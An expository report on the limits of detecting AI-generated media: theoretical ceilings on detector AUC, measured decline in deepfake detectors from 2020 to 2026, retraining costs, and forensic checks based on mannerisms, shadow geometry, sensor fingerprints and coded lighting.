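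### A ceiling for every detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues showed that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text limits the AUC of any detector. Their argument applies equally to images. For images, TV is the largest difference, across all sets of possible images, between the probability that a real image falls in the set and the probability that a generated image does.

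Suppose there are only three kinds of image:

| | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real images | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of generated images | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The largest difference is 0.1, either for kind C alone or for B and C together, so TV is 0.1. A detector that flags every image of kind C has a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%.

The ceiling on AUC follows in four steps:

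1. At any threshold, a detector flags some set of images. Its recall is the probability that a generated image falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the same probability for a real image.
2. By the definition of TV, recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. It also cannot exceed 1.
3. Plot the highest possible recall against the false positive rate. The line starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays flat.
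4. AUC is the area under this line. The whole square has an area of 1, and the triangle above the line has two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2.

Therefore:

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

This gives the ceilings mentioned earlier, 0.875 for a TV of 0.5 and 0.595 for a TV of 0.1. Even the best detector may not reach the ceiling. In the example with three kinds of image, the best possible ranking puts C above B and B above A, and it gives an AUC of 0.565.

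The second step matters more for screening. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 51% if TV is 0.5 and 11% if TV is 0.1.

### How close generators are to the ceiling

The formula says nothing about the actual distance between real and generated images, but a successful detector provides evidence about it. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, gives the relationship for equal numbers of real and generated items:

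TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

ACEF was 94.3% accurate on FLUX, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.89 between the real and generated images in that test. UnivFD was 48.4% accurate on the same generator. The images differed enough for a detector to do much better, so the ceiling that TV sets on accuracy doesn't explain UnivFD's failure.

A large total variation distance (TV) in one test does not guarantee easy detection elsewhere, because TV counts every difference between the two collections, including differences in subject or camera. Garland points out that a detector's failure does not show that TV is small, since a better detector might succeed.

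Sadasivan and colleagues found that their estimates of TV for text fell as language models became more advanced. Garland puts their estimates at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) from GPT-3 models. The corresponding ceilings are 0.68 and 0.82.

### More pixels as more evidence

An earlier result approached the problem from the other side. Agarwal and Varshney (2019), in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, asked how low the best detector's error rate must be if a GAN cannot match real images exactly. Let d be the smallest TV that the GAN's design can achieve, and n the number of pixels. The chance that the best detector makes a mistake is then at most:

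(1 − d²)^(n/2)

If d is 0.1, this is about 0.6 for 100 pixels, which is no help, but only 0.007 for 1,000 pixels. Agarwal and Varshney concluded that a GAN would have to be extremely accurate to escape detection at high resolution.

The formula simplifies the problem by treating every pixel as an independent sample. In real pictures, neighboring pixels are usually similar, so a million pixels provide far fewer than a million independent pieces of evidence. The distance d also concerns only individual pixels. A generator could match the overall mix of colors exactly and still arrange them into an impossible scene. In that case, d would be zero and the formula would give no guarantee.

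### Many samples from one source

Independence is more plausible when the samples are separate posts from one account. For such cases, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues calculated in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* how many samples are needed to overcome the ceiling. If TV is δ for a single sample, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² samples. That is about 100 for δ = 0.1 and 10,000 for δ = 0.01, each multiplied by a constant that depends partly on the AUC required.

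The square arises because the gap between the expected counts for human and AI posts grows in proportion to the number of posts, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose a feature appears in 50% of human posts and 60% of AI posts, so that δ is 0.1. With one post, a detector has an AUC of only 0.55. With 100 posts, the expected counts are 50 for a person and 60 for an AI, with a standard deviation of about 5. The two groups still overlap, but the AUC rises to about 0.92. With 400 posts, the expected counts are 200 and 240, the standard deviation is about 10, and the AUC exceeds 0.99.

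Chakraborty and colleagues also tested text. In one experiment, AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when a classifier received two passages from the same source instead of one. If the scores followed bell curves, combining two equally informative ones would raise AUC to only about 0.81, so training the classifier on pairs may have helped in ways beyond adding a second passage.

The main result assumes that the samples are independent and that either a person or an AI produced all of them. An account that mixes human and AI samples breaks the second assumption. Chakraborty and colleagues extended the result to related samples, such as sentences on the same topic, and found that detection then requires more samples.

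### One sample from an unknown author

Many decisions concern a single item. Garland considers a university that has one essay and wants to know whether the student or an AI wrote it. Sadasivan's and Chakraborty's arguments both compare AI text with one known distribution of human text, but every student writes differently, and the university does not know how this student writes. It also cannot collect more samples.

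Variation between students limits detection even if AI text never gets closer to average human writing. Suppose 10% of students each write within a total variation distance of 0.05 of AI text, and a detector catches 80% of AI essays. Its recall can exceed its false positive rate for any of these students by at most 0.05, so it must flag at least 75% of their genuine essays. Even if it flags no genuine essays by other students, its overall false positive rate is at least 7.5%.

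Protecting every student is harder still. If the university requires a false positive rate of no more than 1% for each student, and one student's writing is within 0.05 of AI text, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. Garland chose these figures for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The same problem could occur with photographs, since a detector that rarely flags real pictures overall might still flag most of the ones taken with one kind of phone.

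Garland recommends measuring false positive rates separately for different groups of students and kinds of assignment, and not using a detector's score as the only evidence of misconduct. Universities could also build a profile of each student from several pieces of writing. The profile would be an individual baseline, like the one in the biological passport, and would have the same weakness if the student was already using AI for the first essays.

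## Measured loss of accuracy in deepfake detectors, 2020–2026

To measure decay, researchers test an unchanged detector on newer fakes. But newer fakes usually come from a new dataset, with different people, subjects and compression, so a lower score can have several causes. In most tests since 2025, detectors missed more of the newer fakes. Some detectors lost a few points of AUC while others fell to the level of guessing, and much of that variation comes from differences between the tests.

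### Early warnings

In 2020 Facebook ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest for detectors. The best entry on the public test videos was about 83% accurate, but the contest winner was about 65% accurate on a hidden set of videos. The hidden videos were not necessarily newer, so the contest did not measure decay.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports that leading open-source detectors lost 45–50% of their AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of fakes that circulated on social media, compared with academic test sets. This left them close to random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. The best open-source image detector, Ojha's linear classifier, had an AUC of 0.56, and the best open-source video detector reached 0.63. The best commercial detectors reached 0.90 for images and 0.79 for video.

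Retraining on part of the collection raised the video detector's AUC from 0.63 to 0.82, but no retrained image detector exceeded 0.73. Material from social media also differs from academic test sets in compression and subject matter, so the detectors' age explains only some of the loss.

### Two versions of one dataset

The six-month test by Richings and colleagues reduced this problem by using two versions of the same dataset, DeepSpeak, in which people talk and gesture in front of webcams. Each version contains real and fake videos of about 200 people. The older version first came out in August 2024, and its makers generated the newer one in April 2025.

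The fakes in the older version are all face swaps or lip-sync videos, in which software changes only the mouth to match new speech. About half of the newer fakes are avatars, which software animates from a single still image.

The detector had two parts. One neural network examined individual frames, and another examined the order of the frames. The second part added only a few percentage points of accuracy, so most of the useful evidence was in single frames. These are the results for every combination of training and test data:

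| Trained on | Tested on | Fakes caught | Genuine videos flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Older | 98.7% | 2.7% | 0.997 |
| Newer | Newer | 99.2% | 0.3% | 0.998 |
| Older | Newer | 64.2% | 4.2% | 0.902 |
| Newer | Older | 97.8% | 24.2% | 0.945 |

A detector trained on similar fakes caught 99.2% of the newer ones, so they were not harder to detect in general. The older detector did worse because it had learned the wrong features for detecting them. The new type of fake probably accounts for part of the drop to 64.2%, so the figure does not measure how much face swaps and lip-sync videos improved between the two versions.

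### How much a new threshold would recover

The older detector was already flagging slightly more genuine videos than before, so lowering its threshold to catch more fakes would not have solved the problem. Raising the threshold to bring false alarms back down would have made it miss even more fakes.

We can estimate the trade-off by assuming that the scores of fake and genuine videos each follow a bell curve, and choosing curves that match the published recall, false positive rate and AUC:

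| Genuine videos flagged | Fakes caught (estimate) |
|---|---|
| 2.7% | 59% |
| 4.2% | 64% (measured) |
| 10% | 75% |
| 20% | 84% |

A new threshold could therefore recover about a third of the lost recall if users accepted false alarms on 10% of genuine videos. Most of the loss came from worse ranking, which a new threshold cannot fix.

In other cases the threshold is the main problem. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* describes a system from BitMind, a company that sells deepfake detection. On images from four tools, most of which fill in part of a picture, the system caught only 41% to 53% of the fakes at its standard threshold, although its AUC was at least 0.98 for each tool. With a lower threshold, it would have caught most of the fakes with few extra false alarms.

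### Why the reverse test did better

The detector trained on newer videos caught 97.8% of the older fakes, but it also flagged 24.2% of the older genuine videos. Recall alone therefore exaggerates its advantage. The two directions differ less in AUC, at 0.945 and 0.902.

Richings and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer fakes, which are more varied and realistic. A detector trained on difficult examples should do better on easy ones. But this does not explain the false alarms. Genuine webcam videos do not depend on any generator, so the two versions probably also differ in their recordings or in the people who appear in them. These differences may also cause some of the loss in the forward direction.

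### How much new data a detector needs

Richings and colleagues also tested how much new material it takes to repair an outdated detector. They retrained the single-frame network on 10%, 20%, 50% or all of the people in the newer training set, starting either from the old detector or from a network trained only to recognize objects in ordinary photographs.

The old detector was the better starting point when the new data came from only a few dozen people, but the general network did better with about 100 or more. The difference was largest for avatars, on which the general network reached an F1 score of 81.2% with half of the new data, compared with 61.7% for the old detector. Training on older fakes had apparently made it harder for the old detector to learn a new type.

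### Simulations in date order

In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) simulated about seven years of regular updates to a detector. They arranged six public datasets by release date, from 2018 to 2024. In each simulated month, the detector trained on a small number of images from the datasets already released. Each dataset was half as likely to be chosen as the one released after it.

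One study ran more than 600 simulations, training four small neural networks on a sequence of datasets with eight update methods. Many of the detectors remained accurate on datasets they had already seen. The best had an average AUC of 0.915 on these, but only 0.528 on datasets later in the sequence. Average AUC on future datasets was between about 0.47 and 0.57 for every combination of network and update method.

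Fontana and colleagues summarize the decline in a formula:

AUC = 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54ᵏ

The best AUC that any simulation reached on the very next dataset was 0.594, which is 0.094 above guessing. On average, the detectors kept 54% of this advantage when tested one dataset further ahead. The formula assumes that the same fraction survives each further step, with k as the number of steps:

| k | Advantage over guessing | AUC |
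|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.094 | 0.594 |
| 1 | 0.094 × 0.54 = 0.051 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 0.051 × 0.54 = 0.027 | 0.527 |
| 3 | 0.027 × 0.54 = 0.015 | 0.515 |

The formula describes the decline of an advantage that was tiny from the start. The 54% is also unreliable because it averages ratios between very small numbers. If a detector's AUC is 0.51 on the next dataset and 0.48 on the one after, its ratio is −2, and a few such cases can change the average considerably.

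### Different datasets or different generators?

Fontana and colleagues conclude that each generator leaves a unique signature that does not help a detector recognize the next one. But a new generator cannot explain the low scores on the last dataset, CIFAKE, because both it and the dataset before it, COCOFake, include images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. No detector that had trained on COCOFake had an AUC above 0.594 on CIFAKE.

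The datasets differ in many other ways. The earliest contains low-resolution face-swap videos, while COCOFake contains more than a million images. A detector trained to find flaws in swapped faces is unlikely to work on a generated picture of a kitchen. The simulations are good evidence that detectors fail when everything about the material changes, but they provide little evidence of how quickly a change of generator alone makes a detector obsolete.

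### Smaller losses on AI-GenBench

AI-GenBench, a collection of images from 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024, gives a much more favorable result. It divides the generators by release date into nine groups of four. A detector trains on the first group and is tested on the second, then trains on the first two and is tested on the third, and so on. All test images go through the same processing, which imitates the compression of pictures shared online.

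Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, tested detectors built on four vision models. The table gives their average AUC on generators they had trained on and on the next four:

| Vision model | Generators seen in training | Next four generators |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| CLIP, large version | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
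| CLIP, smaller version | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Each detector lost some accuracy on newer generators, but none fell close to chance. EfficientNet-B0 is also a small network, so small size does not explain the near-chance results of Fontana's networks. The AI-GenBench detectors trained on far more images per update than Fontana's did, and their test changed the generators without also switching from face videos to everyday scenes.

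Compressing the training images up to three times, as happens when images are shared repeatedly, raised the average AUC on the next generators from 0.90 to 0.93. Combining this with four passes through the data instead of one brought the DINOv2 detector to 0.97.

These are averages over a long period, so they can hide poor results on one generator in a group, and do not show recall at a strict threshold. AI-GenBench consists mainly of fully generated images, so the results may not apply to face swaps or small edits.

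### AI images flagged on X

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested detectors on images posted on the social network X, where users can attach a "Community Note" to a misleading post. The researchers collected 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that notes and an AI model identified as AI-generated. For comparison, they took an equal number of real photographs, matched by year, that users had posted with misleading captions.

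They tested three specialized detectors and three general AI models that can interpret images, without retraining any of them. These are the recall figures for four of the systems:

| System | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialized) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free (specialized) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 (general) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

Over the whole period, the specialized detectors flagged 25% to 31% of the real photographs as fake, a high but fairly stable rate. By late 2025, RINE correctly classified only about 54% of all images, barely better than guessing. Lowering its threshold would have caught more fakes, but it was already flagging almost a third of the real photographs.

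The labels were fairly reliable. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they agreed with 91% of the AI labels and 92% of the labels for miscaptioned photographs. But Gemma 3 also helped assign the labels, using the text of the post and the note, so its results may be too favorable. The collection also leaves out any AI image that no user noticed. If those images are harder for detectors too, recall on all AI images was even lower.

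The images that users flag may also have changed between 2023 and 2025, for instance in subject or style. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* controlled for subject by using descriptions of real paintings to generate 10,000 new pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The detectors still missed many of these pictures but wrongly flagged few of the real paintings. This fits Ojha's finding that detectors tend to treat anything unfamiliar as real.

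### Release date and type of fake

If detectors decay because generators improve, newer generators should be harder to detect. Biswas compared 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024, using a detector trained on face swaps. Newer generators did tend to be harder, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.30 between release date and AUC). The type of fake mattered much more:

| Type of fake | Released | Average AUC | Range |
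|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | 2016–2023 | 0.91 | 0.82–0.95 |
| Face reenactment | 2019–2023 | 0.64 | 0.43–0.82 |
| Fully synthetic face | 2020–2024 | 0.63 | 0.43–0.77 |

The detector had an AUC of 0.94 on BlendFace, a face-swap method from 2023, but 0.47 on Wav2Lip, a lip-sync program from 2019. A detector can therefore fail on an old generator and work well on a new one that makes the type of fake the detector was trained on.

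Biswas finds that release date has no further effect once he holds AUC, or "competence", fixed, but this finding applies to calibration and not to detection itself. For the raw scores, holding AUC fixed reduced the correlation between release date and calibration error from 0.30 to 0.01. When he used a correction fitted to familiar fakes, as a real user would have to, the correlation was 0.36 with or without AUC held fixed. With only 21 generators, that correlation is not statistically significant, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect.

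The finding is also compatible with decay. A lower AUC on newer fakes is a form of decay, so holding AUC fixed removes the loss that other researchers measured. Still, Biswas's results suggest that a detector's age is a poor guide to its reliability. Users need to know which types of fakes the detector can recognize and whether they now receive those types.

### How well people do

People are also worse at recognizing newer AI images. Epoch AI, a research group, found that people's accuracy was 71% on early Midjourney images but 54% on images from models released since 2025. If half of the images are real, guessing is right 50% of the time.

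Training can help people spot AI-generated images, at least of faces. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the Australian National University, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers first asked 45 people to judge whether faces were real or AI-generated. The participants then completed six blocks of 96 training tasks. In each task, they learned whether a face was real and rated it on qualities such as symmetry, attractiveness and memorability.

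Afterwards, the participants' average accuracy had "nearly doubled", and the best achieved "near-perfect accuracy". Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the average must have started at around 50% or lower. Earlier studies also found that people did worse than chance on AI-generated faces.

According to the researchers, generators learn from thousands of faces and so produce ones close to the average. People rated the AI faces as more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive. Averageness may last longer as a cue than a missing finger, because fixing one visible mistake would not remove it. But it depends on how current generators work. A developer who wanted more varied faces could weaken the cue without trying to deceive anyone, and people trained on today's faces would then need retraining too.

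Human and automated judgments are also becoming less independent. Chrysidis and colleagues report that Community Notes contributors increasingly cite answers from AI systems such as Grok as evidence that an image is fake. In their test, Grok missed more than half of the AI-generated images from late 2025, so people who rely on it may miss many of the same fakes.

### The cost of updating a detector

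Regular retraining is the obvious response to decay, and it need not take much computing time. For one of Fontana's networks, training on all the data took about 52 hours on a single graphics card, and users would have to repeat this for each new generator. The most accurate method of gradual updating took about 18 minutes over the whole simulation and reached a final AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.871 for full retraining.

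A detector that trains only on new fakes can forget older ones. One solution, called replay, is to mix some of the old examples with the new ones. Pellegrini and colleagues used all the images from the newest group of generators, half of those from the previous group, a third of those from the group before that, and so on. This needed 43% as much computing as retraining on everything, and AUC on the next generators was 0.9 percentage points lower on average. The share of computing needed falls as the collection grows, from 75% for the first update to 26% for the eighth.

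Pellegrini and colleagues also found that updating an existing detector worked better than starting again from a general vision model. Richings and colleagues found the opposite when they had enough new data. One possible reason for the difference is that Pellegrini's fresh models made only one pass through the data at each update, while the existing detectors also had the benefit of their earlier training. The new avatars in Richings's data may also have made the old detector's earlier training less useful.

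When updating a detector, getting new examples is often harder than getting enough computing power. Anyone can generate thousands of images with a public generator, but if the forger's software is private, defenders have to find its output and establish that it is fake. The number of examples they need depends on the repair. Biswas found that about 100 labeled frames were enough to restore calibration. Richings and colleagues needed videos of about 100 people before a newly trained detector did better than an updated old one. As with malware classifiers, frequent retraining works only if correct labels arrive quickly.

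### How long the gap stays open

BitMind's system is designed to shorten the delay. It draws on a continuous contest in which some participants submit generated media and others submit detectors. Those who submit media earn more if their fakes fool the current detectors, so the contest produces adaptation as well as drift. The organizers refresh the test material about every four hours.

The company tested three versions of its detectors on media from recent generators that the first version had never seen:

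| Version | Image AUC | Video AUC |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The later versions had trained on other media from the same families of generators, so the test shows how much accuracy an update recovers, not how well the detectors handle new kinds of generators. The versions may differ in design as well as training data. New fakes can enter the contest within hours, but the versions tested were about two to three months apart, so a customer using the November version would have had the lower accuracy until the next one replaced it.

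BitMind also tested the April detectors on fakes that participants made ten to twelve weeks later. The image detector caught 92.9% of the fakes in the first week, 92.0% in the second and 91.7% in the third. The video detector caught 78.9%, 80.5% and 81.4% in the same weeks. Neither rate fell rapidly, but three weeks is a short period, and there are no comparable figures from April. The test contained no genuine media, so it could not measure any change in false alarms.

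Retraining also helps only if new fakes still contain something a detector can learn. Richings and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as generators improve, and the limit on AUC would then apply however often developers updated their detectors.

Users would benefit from knowing when a detector has begun to fail, preferably before anyone has labeled the new fakes. Biswas tested a simple warning sign, the detector's average uncertainty over a batch of images. Uncertainty is highest when a score is near 0.5 and falls as the score approaches 0 or 1. On his main detector, this measure distinguished generators that caused large calibration errors from those that did not with an AUC of 0.99. It tracked accuracy much less closely on one of his other two detectors. It would also miss a generator whose fakes the detector confidently labels as real.

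## Checking media without relying on generator traces, 2019–2026

Retraining a detector of generator traces helps only until the next generator arrives, so researchers have also looked for evidence that does not depend on the generator, such as how one person moves, how light behaves, how cameras record a scene, or who signed a file. Some of this evidence would be hard to fake, but other kinds have lasted mainly because generators cannot yet reproduce them.

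### How one person moves

In *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019) built a separate detector for each of five American politicians, based on the characteristic way each one combines facial expressions and head movements. Barack Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. A deepfake can disturb this pattern because another person usually supplies the expressions, or software changes only the mouth.

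The software measures 20 features in every frame: the strength of 16 facial muscle movements, two rotations of the head, and the width and opening of the mouth. Agarwal and colleagues left out blinking because it did not differ enough between people. For each pair of features, they calculated the correlation, a number from −1 to 1, over a ten-second clip. Suppose a smile has strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 over four frames. If the head tilts by 1, 2, 4 and 5 degrees in those frames, the correlation is 0.99. If it tilts by 4, 2, 5 and 1 degrees, the correlation is −0.42. Twenty features form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, so each clip becomes a list of 190 numbers.

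A one-class support vector machine then learns a boundary around the lists from genuine clips and rejects any clip whose list falls outside it. Like the biological passport, this method compares a person with their own record. An ordinary classifier trained to distinguish Obama from other people would have accepted nearly all the lip-sync fakes of him, because they resemble him much more than they resemble anyone else.

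The submission draft of *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* reports these results for Obama, using a model trained on most of 12.5 hours of footage. In a "puppet-master" fake, an actor's movements animate a picture of Obama.

| Genuine Obama compared with | AUC, 10-second clips | AUC, longer segments | Genuine clips accepted if 1% of the others pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random people | 0.95 | 0.98 | 62% |
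| Comedic impersonators | 0.94 | 0.99 | 56% |
| Face swaps | 0.95 | 0.99 | 61% |
| Lip-sync fakes | 0.83 | 0.93 | 30% |
| Puppet-master fakes | 0.97 | 1.00 | 40% |

At that strict setting, the detector would reject between 38% and 70% of genuine ten-second clips. Lip-sync fakes were the hardest to detect because they keep most of Obama's own movements. Using only the 29 most useful correlations raised the AUC on lip-sync clips to 0.95, but the researchers used some of the fakes to choose those correlations, so this version no longer relied on genuine footage alone.

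The AUC for clips was still between 0.92 and 0.97 after the researchers compressed the videos to a much lower quality. For a detector that looked for flaws in the pixels, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.71 on the face swaps. That detector was no better than guessing on the lip-sync fakes at either quality.

The main failure was on genuine videos of Obama in other situations. The AUC for clips fell to 0.61 when he looked at an interviewer instead of the camera, or paused and looked down while thinking. Adding such interviews to the training data raised it only to 0.82. The baseline described how a person behaves when giving a certain kind of speech, so a real video from an unusual occasion could easily look fake.

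### Fewer hours of footage

Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes*, added the positions of the shoulders, elbows and wrists, which gave 32 features and 496 feature pairs. They trained the model on over eight hours of video of Zelenskyy. The model caught 17% of lip-sync clips using facial movements alone and 12% using gestures alone. Using both, it caught 95% and accepted 97% of genuine clips.

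The test included only about three minutes of fake Zelenskyy video, including one fake from a video that had circulated during the war. The researchers also split overlapping clips at random between training and testing, so some of the same footage appeared in both, which probably made the model look better at recognizing genuine video. They expected the combination to remain reliable "for at least a few years" because generators concentrated on faces and voices, and hands were difficult to synthesize. That expectation depends on how generators develop, much as the early hopes for blinking and pulse did.

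Later systems need less material. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) says that models of facial motion need about an hour of video per person and still have to cover a broader range of camera angles. *Watch Those Words* (2023) describes comparing a speaker's facial movements with their words, so a forger would have to imitate how that person says particular words. The system in *Guard Me If You Know Me* (2025) works from a few photographs, but it checks the person's appearance, not their mannerisms.

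Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026), in *MOTIF*, trained a detector on genuine videos of nearly 5,500 people. To protect somebody new, it compares a suspicious video with reference videos of that person, without further training. It fits a three-dimensional model of a face to every frame and records the shape of the face, its expression and the position of the head. The table gives average AUCs over four collections of deepfakes:

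| Detector | Learns from | Original videos | After heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipForensics | Real and fake videos | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| RealForensics | Real and fake videos | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| MOTIF | Real videos, plus references | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| ID-Reveal | Real videos, plus references | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| POI-Forensics | Real videos, plus references | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Person-specific detectors therefore do best on the video people share online, which platforms usually compress. MOTIF is still weak on some lip-sync fakes, with an AUC of 0.64 on one collection.

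Affatato and colleagues also tested which measurements mattered. On three of the collections, the full set had an AUC of 0.906, face shape alone reached 0.904, and expression and head position alone reached 0.897. Averaging every measurement over the clip, which removes all movement, still gave an AUC of 0.890. Most of the accuracy therefore does not depend on a person's mannerisms, and the detector may largely be detecting small errors in face shape. A generator that copied faces more precisely could weaken it without reproducing how a person moves.

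Generators could learn mannerisms too. A forger has access to the same public footage used to train the detector, and a developer could penalize a generator during training whenever the 190 correlations in its output differed from the real person's. ExposeAnyone, a 2026 detector cited by Affatato and colleagues, is built from a model that learns to produce one person's expressions from audio, and a forger could use the same kind of model to animate a fake. A lip-sync fake made from genuine footage already has the right head movements, so only the mouth has to match.

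### Where the shadows point

Light travels in straight lines, so a lamp, the corner of a box and the shadow of that corner all lie on one line. A camera records straight lines as straight lines, apart from lens distortion. If a single lamp or the sun lights the scene, lines drawn in the picture from each point on a shadow through the point that casts it must meet where the light source would appear, which may be outside the frame. Farid (2022) explains this test in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* and applies it to generated images.

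Here is an example with three boxes. Positions are in hundreds of pixels, measured from the lower left corner of the image:

| Corner of box | Shadow of corner | Line through both |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | (1, 2) | y = 2x |
| (6, 4) | (6, 2) | x = 6 |
| (9, 3) | (10, 0) | y = 30 − 3x |

All three lines pass through (6, 12), so the shadows are consistent with a light source there. If the last shadow were 100 pixels further right, at (11, 0), its line would be y = 16.5 − 1.5x, which crosses x = 6 at a height of 7.5 instead of 12. The three lines would no longer share a point. The point closest to all of them, about (5.2, 9.4), would miss them by 40 to 77 pixels. Marking a corner slightly wrong would cause a small miss, but a large one suggests that the scene is physically impossible. The test needs at least three pairs, because two lines nearly always meet somewhere.

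Reflections and perspective follow the same geometry. Lines joining objects to their reflections in a flat mirror are parallel in the real scene, and so are the edges of a tiled floor that run in the same direction. In a picture, each set of parallel lines that recedes from the camera must converge at one vanishing point.

Farid asked DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, for 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny sidewalk. The shadows looked plausible at first glance, but all 25 pictures failed the shadow test. In 25 pictures of kitchens, the lines of the floor tiles converged correctly to within a few pixels, but the perspective of the counters was inconsistent with that of the floor. Reflections were much worse, and in 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and a mirror, the reflection was obviously disconnected from the scene.

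Farid's companion paper, *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022), found that the overall lighting of generated images was close to that of photographs, although it sometimes varied significantly within an image. Farid left open whether larger models would get lighting right. He wrote that it "may just be a matter of time" before generators became fully consistent in perspective.

### Do newer generators still fail?

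Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, automated the search for geometric errors. They trained three classifiers on geometric information from pictures, not the pictures themselves. One used outlines of objects and their shadows, another used straight lines, and the third used a map of the perspective. They tested these on pictures that an ordinary detector could not classify reliably. On indoor scenes where that detector performed near chance, with an AUC of 0.51, the line classifier reached 0.82.

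The researchers trained the classifiers on images from one generator, Kandinsky 3, but the classifiers also worked on images from DALL·E 3, Adobe Firefly and two others. They failed on DeepFloyd until the researchers trained them on its images. Some of the signal may not have come from impossible geometry, because simple statistics, such as how shadows and lines were distributed, also distinguished generated images better than chance, though less well than the classifiers did.

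Sarkar and colleagues speculated that correcting the geometry would require a new generator design, not just more data. A later experiment suggests generators have at least learned roughly where shadows go. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, removed an object's shadow from real photographs and asked an AI image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, to add one without telling it which way the shadow should point. Human judges found that the new shadow pointed the right way in 85.9% of scenes. But a shadow can point in the right general direction and still fail the line test, as the moved shadow in the example does.

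Other recent work still reports errors. *ControlVP* (2025) calls inconsistent vanishing points a prominent issue in models such as Stable Diffusion, and introduces a tool that uses building outlines to correct them. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) lists water, glass and mirrors among the scenes where current generators often fail. None of these papers repeats Farid's shadow test on the leading generators of late 2026, so they don't show how often those generators would fail it.

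Chatbots cannot yet reliably tell whether shadows are physically correct. Morita and colleagues showed AI models two versions of a scene, one with the object and its shadow reversed, and asked which was correct. People chose correctly 91% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 63% and GPT-5 54%, where guessing gives 50%. An image editor's knowledge of how to draw shadows can help with detection. When 18 open models could first ask the editor to draw the shadow and then compare the two versions with it, their average accuracy rose from 51% to about 74%.

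Manual analysis is slow. According to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), Farid remained confident in his investigations but told students that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over" on social media. In Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), he said that deepfakes were evading tools he had created. Passing the geometric tests also doesn't prove that a picture is a photograph, because a forger can build the scene in conventional 3D graphics software, which calculates shadows and reflections exactly.

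### What genuine recordings have in common

Detectors can also look for properties of genuine recordings. The pixels on a camera's sensor differ slightly in sensitivity to light. If one pixel responds 1% more strongly than its neighbors, it will be about 1% too bright in every photograph. Averaging this error over many photographs from one camera gives a fingerprint, and an analyst can check whether a new photograph contains it. An edited area often lacks the fingerprint, even if the editing software is new.

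Matching a photograph to a camera's sensor fingerprint requires the camera or a collection of its photographs, and compression weakens the fingerprint. Modern phones combine and process several exposures, which can disturb it. If the owner has posted many photographs online, a forger can estimate the fingerprint from them and add it to a fake.

Other detectors learn what real images look like. In 2024, Davide Cozzolino and colleagues published a method that uses a compression program trained only on real photographs. The program uses the pixels it has already processed to assign a probability to each possible value of the next one. If the correct value has a probability of 1/4, storing it takes 2 bits; at 1/16, it takes 4 bits. For a real photograph, the total number of bits should be close to the total expected from these probabilities. A generated image may take more or fewer bits than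 expected.

The detector's training data contain no fakes, so new generators cannot make them out of date, but changes in real photographs can. When phone makers introduce new processing, real pictures may start to look unusual, and the detector will raise more false alarms, as anomaly detectors did after software updates. Generators are also designed to match real images, so the gap between real and generated images should shrink as generators improve.

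### A code in the lighting

In 2025, Peter Michael, Abe Davis and colleagues at Cornell University proposed adding evidence to the scene being filmed. Their method, noise-coded illumination, makes lamps flicker in a secret pattern too faint for people to notice. Anyone who films in the room with any camera records the pattern, whether or not they cooperate.

To check a video, someone who knows the code multiplies each pixel's brightness in each frame by that frame's code value, then averages the results across the frames. Suppose the code for four frames is +1, −1, −1, +1, and a pixel lit by the lamp has brightnesses of 101, 99, 99 and 101. The average is (101 − 99 − 99 + 101) ÷ 4 = 1. If a forger covers that pixel with something whose brightness stays at 100, the average is zero.

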